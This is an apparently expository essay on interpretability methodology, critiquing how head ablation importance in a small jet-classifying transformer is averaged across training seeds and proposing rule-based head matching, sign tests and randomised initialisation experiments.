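*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablated the 16 heads of a small transformer that classifies particle jets, and averaged each head's importance over five training seeds. The top two heads scored 1.49 ± 0.05 and 1.47 ± 0.05. The paper takes such results as early evidence that the circuit reflects the task and data rather than the random starting weights.

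It is surprising that the same head number is so consistent across the five networks, because renumbering a layer's heads along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. If the starting weights are independent, a given role is equally likely to end up in any of the layer's heads. With four heads in a layer, the chance that the same one is the most important in all five networks is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. The result would make more sense if the runs shared their starting weights, or if someone had matched the heads across networks before averaging.

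For independently trained networks, a claim about "head 3" must therefore be restated as a claim about a rule, such as "the head that attends most strongly to earlier copies of the current word". The researcher applies the rule in each network and compares the chosen head with others in its layer. If ablating the chosen head does more damage than ablating the others in all five networks, a one-sided sign test gives p = 1/32, or 0.031. Reruns that change only the prompts don't count as replicates in this sense. Li and colleagues say that their seeds vary the prompts and the search, not the trained model.

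Each observation requires roughly one full training run, which is feasible for a model with 16 heads but takes too much compute for most large language models. Like adding prompts, retraining does not remove a selection rule's bias toward early heads.

Retraining allows a true randomised experiment, in which the researcher assigns the property before training. In each network, the researcher could pick one head in a layer at random and set its starting weights so that it attends to earlier copies of the current word. Any later difference between that head and the others in its layer would be due to the assigned starting weights or to chance. This would be good evidence about how those starting weights affect a head, but it would not show why a head in an existing model that developed the same attention pattern by itself has a large effect.
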